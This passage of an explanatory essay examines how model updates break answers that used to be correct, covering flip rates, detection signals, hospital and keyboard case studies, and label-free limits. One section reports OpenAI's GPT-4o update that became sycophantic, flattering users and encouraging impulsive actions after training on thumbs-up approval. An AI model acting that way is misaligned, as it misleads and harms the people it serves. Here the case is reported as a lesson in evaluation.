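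A score of 0.40 means that the new model got wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right. The new model may not have been more accurate overall. Bansal and colleagues report that it was better at ranking patients by risk, but they do not give either model's accuracy. With that score, accuracy can rise only if the old model was right on fewer than 62.5% of patients, because otherwise it made too few errors for the new model's corrections to outnumber its new mistakes. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than most updates to a working product.

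### Why retraining moves errors about

Training adjusts a model's internal weights to minimize its average error on the training examples. Many settings of the weights give about the same average error but fail on different examples. Yan and colleagues explain that the setting a training run reaches depends on the starting weights, the network's design, the data and the training method. The usual training objective does not include the old model's results, so keeping an old correct answer counts for no more than gaining a new one.

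A classifier in effect draws boundaries between classes. Suppose a picture of a husky falls just on the "dog" side of the boundary between "dog" and "wolf". If retraining moves the boundary so that the model recognises some wolves it used to call dogs, it may also start calling the husky a wolf. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points to narrow margins between classes as a cause of these flips from right to wrong. When margins are small, a slight shift in the boundary can turn even confident, correct answers into errors.

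An update is more likely to break correct answers when it adds new classes. Yan and colleagues replaced a model trained to recognise 500 kinds of object with one trained to recognise 1,000, and tested both on the original 500. The new model got 8.1% of the test pictures wrong that the old one had got right, and its error rate was higher too. Starting the new model from the old one's weights did not prevent these negative flips, though training methods that penalise them can make them rarer.

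Small changes to a system tend to break fewer correct answers. Irankhah and Arif tested the keyword search method BM25, which had 1,600 successes on the set of 3,452 questions. When they changed one setting, BM25 lost 20 or 23 of those successes, depending on the setting. When they replaced BM25 with one of three neural search models, the replacement failed on 63 to 97 of them.

### Rates measured in 2026

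How many answers an update breaks also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In the searches that Irankhah and Arif tested, replacing BM25 lost 1.9% to 12.4% of its successes when a relevant passage anywhere in the top ten was enough, and 8.6% to 37.5% when only the first result counted. Every replacement still found more relevant passages overall. On a set of questions that often need several passages, the three replacements lost about 2% of the old successes if one relevant passage was enough, and 12% to 17% if the top ten had to include every relevant passage. Similarly, a user who wants any picture of her dog may hardly notice an update that ruins the search for someone who needs every page of a contract.

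Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used language models in place of human assessors to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They changed the model while keeping the instructions fixed, and counted a grade as correct only if it exactly matched the human one. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, exact matches rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one collection and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. But the newer model also got wrong 5.7% of the judgments that the older model had got right.

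Yu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the older model's correct judgments, but their other results fit only if it is a share of all judgments. They report a loss of 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, and accuracy fell by more than 20 points. GPT-4o Mini was right on 56% to 60% of passages, so losing 28% of its correct judgments could have lowered accuracy by at most 17 points. The Gemini upgrade therefore lost between 10% and 12% of the older model's correct judgments.

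The prompt also affects the loss of correct answers. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the loss was 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with one that made the model work through a list of questions before grading.

Sheng and Lu measured flips in five pairs of successive open models: Qwen2 to 2.5, Qwen2.5 to 3, Llama-3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They added Llama-2 to 3 as an extreme case because the new model was much stronger. Their six benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next piece of text to make its answers reproducible.

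Across the five main pairs, the share of old successes that an update broke ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest figure comes from Mistral on MATH, where the new version lost 248 of 449 correct answers while accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Some of the rates look very different when the denominator changes:

| Update and test | Source | Change in accuracy (points) | Broken, as a share of all items | Broken, as a share of old successes |
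|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained again, ImageNet | Yan and colleagues | −0.05 | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ImageNet | Yan and colleagues | +4.4 | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| BM25 to E5, financial questions, top ten | Irankhah and Arif | +19.6 | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite, relevance | Yu and colleagues | +3.1 and +7.3 | 5.7% | 10–12% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, GSM8K | Sheng and Lu | +3.1 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
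| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | Sheng and Lu | +2.1 | 12.2% | 29.3% |

The last two rows describe the same update. Qwen2.5 got about 91% of the GSM8K problems right but only 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and some of those 42% were probably lucky guesses. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and if two models guess independently among ten, the second will on average miss nine in ten of the questions the first guessed correctly. High flip rates on hard multiple-choice tests therefore include many lucky guesses that a user could never have relied on.

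Luck also affects these results because many language-model products vary their answers to the same question. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They called a question reliably worse if its share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. In the six comparisons where average accuracy rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of all questions got reliably worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, accuracy on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, with 11.3% of questions reliably better and 8.3% reliably worse.

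Xu and Wu simulated a smaller test by picking one of each model's answers to each question at random. Across all nine comparisons, this test found 175 flips from right to wrong, but only 87 were reliable declines, and it missed 115 of the 202 reliable declines. The rates they report may be higher than users would see in everyday work, because they chose benchmarks on which the models were neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong.

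Some of the declines were more in formatting than in content. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking tolerated differences in formatting. A person reading the answers might not mind these differences, but a program that expects an exact format would fail.

### Recognising broken answers without labels

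All these counts require labels. A provider without labels could still protect its users if broken answers had some recognisable feature, such as low confidence. Yan and colleagues found that images whose classification went from right to wrong tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but so did many others, and the measure did not clearly separate the two groups.

Sheng and Lu tested a wider range of signals on language models, some of which come from a single model. One is the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigns to its chosen option or, for a longer answer, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For multiple-choice questions, they also tried the score gap between the top two options and a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention across the question.

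Other signals compare the two models. For multiple-choice questions, output divergence measures how much the probabilities of the options have changed. For longer answers, likelihood drift measures the difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same text, and token-level divergence compares their predictions for each successive word or part of a word. Representation drift compares the models' internal states.

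Sheng and Lu score each signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal gives a randomly chosen negative flip a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that isn't a negative flip. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. For example, if two negative flips have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and three other items have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a flip with another item. The flip has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

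Sheng and Lu first looked only at items that the old model had got right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 across the five pairs. They then tested whether adding each of the other signals improved on confidence alone. Most signals added little on multiple-choice questions and GSM8K. Likelihood drift and token-level divergence helped on MATH for three of the five pairs, and gave the most frequent gains on programming, though the size and direction of the effect varied between updates. Combining several comparison signals rarely beat the best single one.

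The old model's confidence was a less dependable guide to which correct answers the update would break. Low confidence identified these negative flips with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, so it was at best a weak sign that a program would break.

Considering only questions the old model answered correctly requires labels. When Sheng and Lu included every question, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new answer is wrong, but a wrong new answer is a negative flip only if the old answer was right. Without labels, the low-confidence items also include hard questions that both models got wrong, and confidence cannot distinguish these from negative flips.

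An AUROC of 0.63 is only slightly better than chance. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, about 12% of all MMLU-Pro answers were negative flips. If the risk scores of flips and other answers followed bell curves of equal width, checking the riskiest tenth of answers would find about 19% of the flips, and roughly three in four of the checked answers would not be flips.

Output divergence shows the same problem more clearly. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong. On the full set, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because a changed answer may also be a correction or a switch from one wrong answer to another. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 broke 365 answers and, judging by the change in accuracy, corrected about 428, so a changed answer was more likely to be a correction than a loss.

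Knowing whether the old model's answer was correct matters less when that model was nearly always right. On GSM8K, the AUROC of Qwen3's confidence fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 when the old model's errors were included. The AUROC of a few comparison signals also fell little on harder tasks. On MBPP, that of likelihood drift fell from 0.74 to 0.72 for the update from Llama-3 to 3.1. But it fell from 0.75 to 0.63 for Qwen2 to 2.5, and a provider without labels would not know which of these two updates its own resembled.

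### Sending risky requests back to the old model

Sheng and Lu also tried using these signals to prevent losses. They ranked requests by risk, sent the riskiest 10% to the old model and left the rest to the new one. They report three cases, each with a different comparison signal. The last two columns convert their percentages into approximate numbers of answers:

| Update and test | Negative flips caught by comparing models | Caught by new model's confidence | Change in accuracy with comparison signal (points) | Losses repaired | Corrections undone |
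|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 | 12 | 16 |
| Llama-3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 | 5 | 2 |

Choosing requests at random would have caught about 10% of the flips, so the comparison signals did better than chance every time. Going back to the old model also undoes the new model's corrections, so only the Gemma case gave a clear net gain in accuracy. In the Qwen case, going back lost more correct answers than it restored. The Gemma gain was three of 164 programming problems and could easily have been different on another set.

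Accuracy gives a repaired loss and an undone correction the same weight. The fallback is worthwhile when the cost ratio times the number of repaired losses exceeds the number of undone corrections, so a ratio above 1 makes it look better. It is worthwhile in the Llama case at any ratio above 1, and in the Qwen case at any ratio above about 1.33. At a ratio of 2, it would be an improvement in all three cases, ignoring the expense of keeping the old model running.

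A provider could not count on repeating these results, because Sheng and Lu chose the signals after the fact and the best choice differed between updates. In the Qwen case, the new model's confidence detected more flips than the comparison signal, but in the Gemma case it detected none. To choose between the signals, a provider would need labelled examples from the same kind of task. It would also need access to the models' internal probabilities, which companies that only rent a model often lack.

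These tests used small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that answered without an explicit reasoning phase. Xu and Wu found reliable declines in much stronger models that do reason before answering, but they did not test whether any signal could predict which questions the models would get worse at answering.

Benchmark questions are also not linked to particular users, so a flip rate of 6% could mean that every user loses a few answers or that a few users lose many. Results by subject give some idea of how uneven the losses can be. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two pairs of open models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3, but it did reliably worse on 10.3% of all questions, and in physics the declines outnumbered the improvements by about three to two. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but did worse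 in law. It did worse on 12.7% of questions overall, though Cacioli could not rule out chance as an explanation for that figure. A physics student who switched to Llama 3.1 or a lawyer who switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher average could have ended up with a worse model for their own subject.

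## Evidence from patients, keyboard users and chatbot users

Benchmark tests can show how many answers an update breaks, but not who needed them. Hospital records and phone keyboards link each prediction to a person, so researchers can use them to find out who is worse off when a model changes.

### Emergency patients without laboratory results

An emergency department can use a model to estimate each patient's risk and have staff look first at those with the highest estimates. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated updates to such a model using records of 78,475 visits to one American hospital. Three hours after a patient arrived, the model predicted whether the hospital would admit her. The hospital admitted the patient in 44.8% of these visits. The original model used information such as age, urgency on arrival and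 vital signs.

They compared two updates trained on the same additional patients. One kept the model's original input variables, while the other added laboratory results and a marker showing whether a patient had any. By the three-hour point, 83% of patients had laboratory results.

Retraining a model changes some patients' scores even when their inputs stay the same. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measured how much risk estimates vary when a model learns from different samples of training data. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the estimates spanned an interval of 26 percentage points with a simple statistical model trained on 500 examples, and 49 points with a small neural network. Training on 5,000 examples narrowed these intervals to 8 and 15 points.

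In the emergency study, each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores. Siddappa and colleagues count an admitted patient as caught if her visit was flagged. Even a perfect model could catch only about 45% of admitted patients at the first hospital, because more than twice as many visits ended in admission as were flagged. They then wrote down what they expected to find and repeated the test on 100,000 stays at a hospital in another city. The last column shows the results of a fix that sets separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results.

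| Result for the top-20% list | Retrained on old inputs | Laboratory results added | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital: admitted patients without results caught | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| First hospital: all admitted patients caught | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| First hospital: flagged patients who were admitted | 80.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| Second hospital: admitted patients without results caught | 22.6% | 4.9% | 22.4% |
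| Second hospital: all admitted patients caught | 37.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

A typical test set from the first hospital contained about 889 admitted patients without laboratory results. The retrained model flagged about 167 of them, while the model with laboratory data flagged only 38. For each of these patients it stopped flagging, the model with laboratory data flagged about three more admitted patients who did have results. Adding the laboratory data was therefore an improvement if missing one patient counts less than about three times as much as catching another, but all the losses were among patients who had not yet been tested.

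The loss affected every race, age, sex and insurance group the researchers checked. At the second hospital, the relative loss was largest for Black patients without results, whose catch rate fell from 14.9% to 1.6%. Black patients were also the racial group least likely to have been tested within three hours.

### How untested patients lost their place

An untested patient can drop off the list even if nothing about her has changed, because patients whose new results raise their scores can take her place. One version of the update kept the original model and added a separate term for laboratory data. This left the order of untested patients unchanged, but the list included only 7.3% of the untested patients whom the hospital later admitted, because tested patients had moved above them.

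Doctors order tests when they suspect a problem, so 91.5% of admitted patients had results, compared with 76.8% of those who went home or elsewhere. A model trained on these records can also learn that an untested patient is probably at lower risk. Adding a marker for missing results, without any laboratory values, cut the catch rate for untested patients from 18.8% to 9.6%. Adding the values without the marker cut it to 11.6%. When the researchers replaced the laboratory values with random numbers and left out the marker, the rate barely changed, at 18.7%.

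The new data also changed the weights on the old information. The weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41, probably because older patients more often had laboratory results, which captured part of what age had indicated. Age therefore added less to the score of an untested 80-year-old, who had no results to offset the loss. Such changes also altered the order of the untested patients relative to each other. Of the pairs that the original model had ordered correctly, retraining reversed 4.0% and adding laboratory data reversed 5.7%.

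Using decision trees instead of a linear model largely removed this extra reshuffling, but the catch rate for untested patients still fell from 20.3% to 6.0%. Removing the marker was not a dependable solution either. When the model predicted death or admission to intensive care instead, the marker alone made little difference, while the laboratory values alone reproduced the whole fall in the catch rate, from 30.7% to 22.7% on a top-5% list. These figures are less certain because each test set contained only about 24 untested patients who died or were admitted to intensive care.

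### Why better calibration did not protect them

The update was better calibrated than the retrained model for untested patients, although it still overestimated their risk on average. The hospital admitted 22.7% of this group. The retrained model had predicted 33.9%, and the updated model, with laboratory data, predicted 26.7%.

The retrained model's overestimate had kept some untested patients on the list. Suppose the model flags patients who score at least 60%, and an untested woman scores 63%. If an update corrects the overestimate by lowering her score seven points, she drops off the list whether or not she is seriously ill. The model would have a good reason to keep her on the list only if it got better at distinguishing ill untested patients from healthy ones, and it did not. Among untested patients, the probability that a patient who was later admitted scored higher than one who was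 not went from 0.733 to 0.729.

The ranking of untested patients against tested patients changed much more. After retraining, an untested patient the hospital later admitted had a 63.6% chance of scoring above a tested patient it did not admit. With laboratory results added, this chance was 53.2%, little better than random. The list's fixed length does not explain the missed patients either. With a fixed risk cutoff, the model with laboratory data flagged more visits than the retrained model (23.2% against 20.0%) but caught only 5.8% of admitted patients without results.

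### Reserving places on the list

Separate thresholds restored most or all of the lost alerts. With this method, the department keeps the new scores but reserves for untested patients the share of alerts they had under ordinary retraining. At the first hospital, this was about 6% of the list, compared with 1% after the plain update. Each group's places go to its highest-scoring patients. The share of all admitted patients caught fell by only 0.3 percentage points at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second.

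The fix did not work equally well for everyone. Among Black patients without results at the first hospital, it raised the catch rate from 3.9% to 11.7%, still below the 14.2% achieved by retraining. On the top-5% list for death or intensive care, it raised the rate for untested patients to 27.8%, still below the original 30.7%. Using the old share also preserves any unfairness in how the department previously distributed alerts, so Siddappa and colleagues let the clinical team choose the share.

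Methods that tried to preserve individual predictions did less well. Keeping the original model's score for every untested patient achieved a catch rate of 13.9%, and training the new model to preserve correct orderings achieved 11.3%. Keeping a person's prediction unchanged is therefore not enough when what happens to her also depends on other people's predictions. Similarly, a photo whose score has not changed can slip to the second page of ranked search results.

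The department can set the two thresholds without outcome data, because it only needs to know who has laboratory results and how many people in each group the models flag. Discovering the loss does require outcomes. A hospital that records admissions can find it, but only by examining patients with and without laboratory results separately, because the overall catch rate, the share of correct alerts and the calibration all improved.

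A doctor using the list would have trouble seeing the loss, and the untested patient could not see it. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe how users may be unable to tell why a system gives a different output for the same input after an update. There may be no explanation, or it may be buried in technical documents or too long to read during emergency care. They also point out that the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification". Permitted changes, including changes in accuracy for a subgroup, can still affect how far a doctor should rely on the system.

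A hospital can at least check for unstable predictions before outcomes are known. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used data from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes to repeatedly retrain a model that predicted which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They measured how often each patient's prediction changed between successive versions, and classed a patient's predictions as unstable if there was at least one change. Training on all past data gave the most stable predictions, while training only on the latest batch made accuracy fluctuate more and widened differences between groups. Like any disagreement rate, a count of changed predictions does not distinguish corrected errors from new ones.

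The emergency study measured missed alerts in simulated updates, so it does not show that any patient came to harm. Doctors may also have ordered tests because they already expected to admit someone, in which case they would learn little from an alert about that patient. Siddappa and colleagues suggest that alerts may matter most for patients doctors have not yet fully examined, but researchers would have to test this in a working department.

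### Phones that check a model against their owner's typing

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word has an advantage over a photo library, because its owner supplies the correct answer by typing it. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, used this to test personal versions of the language model in Google's keyboard without collecting anybody's text. All phones started with the same shared model. Each phone then carried out five steps:

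1. It split the owner's stored text by date, using the older 80% for training and the newest 20% for testing.
2. It measured how often the shared model predicted the next word in the test text.
3. It trained a personal copy of the model on the older text.
4. It measured the personal copy on the same test text.
5. It sent the accuracy results to Google, but not the text.

With the best training settings, average accuracy rose from 0.166 to 0.19, and 47% of users gained at least 0.02. Other settings were harmful. One lowered average accuracy by 0.019, and a large share of users did worse when the phone made big adjustments after only a few examples.

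The average was not always a good guide to the best settings. One configuration raised it by 0.018 and another by 0.015, but the second gave more people an improvement of over 0.02 (39% against 29%). The second also had more people at both extremes. Google could see this from the distribution of results without knowing which individuals' results had got worse.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a gate that lets a phone use the personal copy only if it beats the shared model on the owner's test text. The phone can make this comparison without sending private text to anyone because it has both models' predictions and the word the owner typed. It could also count positive and negative flips separately and require a larger gain from an update that breaks many predictions. The experiment did not include live use of personal models, so it gives no evidence about how well the gate protects people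 in daily typing.

A short test can also favour the wrong model. With the earlier odds of 6% corrections and 4% breakages, a personal copy would beat the shared model on 50 test words only about 59% of the time, so the phone would often reject a better model. A worse copy, with those odds reversed, would pass about 25% of the time. With 1,000 words, these figures are about 97% and 2%. The test is less reliable on real text because the same names and phrases recur. The gate also relies on a person's future typing resembling her most recent typing.

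The typed word is also an imperfect label, because the owner may tap a suggestion that is close enough to what she meant, and her choice will then count in favour of the model that suggested it. The gate protects only her average accuracy, so a personal copy can pass it by predicting common words better, even if it no longer predicts the surname of a friend she writes to every day.

### On-device tests since 2019

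A gate that can reject new versions of a model becomes more important when a phone keeps training that model. In *Robust Continuous On-Device Personalization for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Sim, Chandorkar and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that a personal speech model can drift badly if the phone accepts every new version. They concluded that the phone needs criteria for rejecting some versions.

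Speech is harder to check than typing because the phone has no record of what the speaker meant to say. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's approach to this problem. When a phone suggests apps, it can treat the app its owner opens as the correct answer, and when it recommends news, it can record which headlines she taps. A dictated message provides no such answer, and her corrections are a biased sample because they include only the errors she noticed and bothered to fix.

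Without labels, Apple used a second model to estimate how likely each recognised word was to be right, and calculated an error rate from these estimates. On 3,654 requests with human transcripts, the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the true one 12.0%. Across phones, however, the estimate was 14.4% for 10,000 requests and settled at about 13% only with 100,000 or more. Paulik and colleagues say that results from individual devices are too uncertain to be useful unless they are pooled over many devices. Apple could therefore use the estimates to tune settings for its users as a whole, but not to tell whether a particular person's speech recognition had got worse.

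*YazSes* (2026) describes a more recent dictation system that stores an encrypted history of dictation on the user's computer and proposes changes, such as new vocabulary or a different speech model. The system tests each proposal on a later part of the history and marks it as unverified if the test does not support it. The user decides whether to accept it. The developers have not yet measured whether this improves accuracy or whether the test rejects unhelpful changes.

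Google has moved some keyboard training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones send encrypted training data to secure servers. The servers can process the data only with programs listed in a public log, so people outside Google can check what happens to it. The system also lets more people's typing influence the model. When training a Japanese model, the older system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones, while the new one used all 17.8 million uploaded sets of data.

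Google ran an A/B test of an English model from the new system, with 3.5 million devices in each group, and found no meaningful difference in typing speed or in how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. This was a good result for Google because the new model also met a stricter privacy standard. But an A/B test cannot show how many people typed faster and how many slower. The 2019 method could show how many people gained or lost accuracy, because each phone tested both models on the same text.

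### A chatbot update that users liked at first

Chatbot companies have plenty of feedback, but a user's approval of an answer does not show that the answer was good for her. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company released over 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the new version was too agreeable. Its answers flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

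The update had looked good in OpenAI's pooled tests, which included questions on mathematics, programming and general usefulness, as well as an A/B test in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks specifically tested for excessive agreement, and OpenAI decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

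Part of the problem was that OpenAI used similar feedback to train the model and to judge it. The update added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's A/B tests then measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so a model trained to earn approval could do well in a test that measured approval. Side-by-side comparisons of old and new answers avoid the problem of rising standards, but they cannot reveal a harm that makes an answer more appealing.

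OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit her job may welcome encouragement and only later realise that it was bad advice. A keyboard's prediction can be checked within seconds, when the user types the next word, but a chatbot user gives a thumbs-up long before anyone knows how the decision turned out.

OpenAI did not estimate how many people received worse advice or were harmed by it. Many of the answers have no single correct label, so the case does not provide a negative flip rate. But it shows that a change can have favourable average results even if the company considers it harmful a few days later. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time, OpenAI acknowledged that "a single default can't capture every preference".

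### Complaints about Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. None of them altered the underlying models, but, as with a model update, users had difficulty proving that a familiar service had declined.

| Change | Period | Effect |
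|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but lower quality for people who kept the default |
| Fault that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive answers in sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Worse programming, with a 3% drop in one broader test |

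The changes affected different people at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not reproduce the problems. The fault with deleted reasoning was especially easy to miss because it appeared only after a session had been idle. As with the untested patients, the losses to people who resumed old sessions showed up only if somebody looked for them.

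Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because in its tests this saved a lot of time and reduced quality only slightly on most tasks. Users could switch back to the higher setting, but most kept the new default even after the company made the choice more visible. Anthropic restored the old default when customers said they would rather have better answers and choose speed for simple tasks.

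InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, backed up her complaint with an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the tool had become more likely to edit code before investigating the problem. This is better evidence than an impression because it compares recorded behaviour over time, but it does not count correct and incorrect results, and Anthropic's account did not confirm all of her claims. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the many complaints were "grounded in real problems".

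Complaints are still not a reliable measure of quality, because people also become less satisfied with chatbots that have not changed. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an update caused a serious fault, and a surge of complaints is twice as likely if it did than if it did not. A surge should then raise the company's estimate to about 18%. That may justify an investigation, but it is weak grounds for withdrawing the update.

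A specific example that the company can reproduce is much stronger evidence, and Anthropic credits such reports with helping it find the faults. The owner of a photo library could collect examples like this by saving the results of a few important searches and repeating the searches after each update. If her passport photo disappears from the results, she can show the provider which search failed, though she still won't know how many others did.

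## What can be guaranteed without any labels

A few saved searches cannot tell the owner of a photo library how many other tags an update broke, but she can limit the possibilities by comparing all her old tags with the new ones. Suppose she has 1,000 pictures and the two models disagree on 60. On the other 940 the tag stays the same, so it is either right both times or wrong both times, and these pictures add nothing to the change in her accuracy. All her positive and negative flips are among the 60. At worst, the old tag was right on all of them and she loses 60 correct tags. At best, the new tag is right on all of them and she gains 60. Her accuracy therefore changes by at most six percentage points either way:

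−disagreement rate ≤ accuracy change ≤ disagreement rate

This limit is exact for her library because software can compare the two models' tags on every picture she owns, with no sampling error and no assumption about other people's pictures. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, notes that the reasoning works only if the score for an answer depends on the answer alone. It fails if the score also depends on confidence, since two models can give the same tag with different confidence. Balachandran traces the idea back to McNemar's 1947 method for comparing paired results and to Madani and colleagues, who showed in 2004 that disagreement also sets a minimum for error. Two different tags cannot both be right, so the old and new models make at least 60 errors between them, and one of them makes at least 30, though the count does not show which one.

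At a cost ratio of 2, the harm to her from the update could be as large as the benefit of 120 corrected tags. The limits also add up across updates, so five updates that each change 60 tags could lower her accuracy by up to 30 points. Comparing her current tags with the original ones may give a smaller limit, because some tags will have changed back.

The limit is most useful when an update changes little. If only eight tags change, she can lose at most 0.8 points. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of identical design that disagreed on 10.4% of pictures. The limit on the loss would have been 10.4 points, although the real difference was zero.

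### Why only "never change" is always safe

A more selective rule might overwrite some of the 60 tags and keep the rest, but no such rule can guarantee that she won't lose accuracy. Suppose a rule changes k stored predictions, where k is at least 1. Because it has no labels, it makes the same changes whatever the correct labels are. The old answer may have been right for every item it changes, in which case it causes k negative flips and no positive ones, leaving her with k fewer correct answers.

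Leaving all the stored predictions alone is therefore the only policy that never makes her worse off. Any rule that changes a prediction makes her worse off if the old answers are all right. A random rule with any chance of changing an answer also has an expected loss in that case. This holds however accurate the new model is on other people's pictures and however low the cost ratio is, because there are no gains to offset the losses when every old answer is right.

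The proof depends on using her current position as the baseline. If the baseline is a full update instead, the same argument supports the opposite policy. If all the new answers are right, any rule that keeps even one old answer where the models disagree leaves her worse off than a full update would. Worst-case reasoning therefore favours the old tags only for someone who already treats them as the baseline, and Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to expose this kind of attachment.

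Even if we rule out the extreme case in which the old model was right on all 60 pictures, she cannot tell without labels whether the update lowered her accuracy. If the old tag is right on 30 of the 60 and the new tag on the other 30, her accuracy stays the same. If the old tag is right on 35 and the new tag on the other 25, her accuracy falls by one point. The pictures and both sets of tags can be identical in the two cases, so no calculation based on them can distinguish one from the other.

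Balachandran uses a pair of cases like this to calculate how many labels an audit needs. Let ρ be the disagreement rate, ε the loss that the audit must detect, and δ the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. On a stream of new items, an audit that reliably approves harmless updates must request on average at least

(ρ² / 4ε²) × ln(1 / 2.4δ)

labels. With 6% disagreement, a loss of one point and a 5% chance of error, this comes to 19.

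### Assuming that labels work the same way everywhere

The proof allows every labelling, however implausible. An analyst can rule many of them out by assuming something about how labels relate to pictures. Träuble and colleagues assume covariate shift between ImageNet and private pictures, which means that the mixture of pictures may differ between the two collections, but any given kind of picture has the same chance of each label in both. The provider can then measure how the update performs on each kind of picture in its labelled collection and weight the results by how common each kind is in the user's library.

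Suppose a labelled collection has 500 pictures of dogs and 500 of cats, and that 20% of the dog pictures and 30% of the cat pictures are blurred. Both models get every clear picture right. The old model tags all blurred pictures "dog" and the new one tags them all "cat", so the update raises accuracy on this collection by five percentage points. The user's library has 720 clear dog pictures, 70 clear cat pictures and 210 blurred pictures.

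Under covariate shift, 60% of her blurred pictures show cats, as in the labelled collection. An alternative assumption, called label shift, is that the collections differ only in how many dogs and cats they contain, so 20% of her dog pictures and 30% of her cat pictures are blurred. Her library then has 900 pictures of dogs and 100 of cats. The two assumptions give opposite verdicts on the update:

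| | Labelled collection | Her library under covariate shift | Her library under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pictures of dogs | 100 | 84 | 180 |
| Blurred pictures of cats | 150 | 126 | 30 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +5.0 | +4.2 | −15.0 |

Both assumptions fit the labelled collection and everything software can detect in her library. For somebody who mostly photographs her dogs, label shift is more believable, because most of her blurred pictures are probably of dogs too.

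*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves that labelled data from one source and unlabelled data from another do not determine a model's accuracy on the second source without an assumption about how the two differ. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under covariate shift can be wrong under label shift. The paper also proposes a practical method, which learns a confidence threshold from labelled data and estimates accuracy as the share of unlabelled items above it. In the example, the new model is right on 91.6% of her pictures under covariate shift and 82.0% under label shift. Its confidence is the same in both cases, so this method would give the same estimate for both, and at least one of the two estimates would be wrong.

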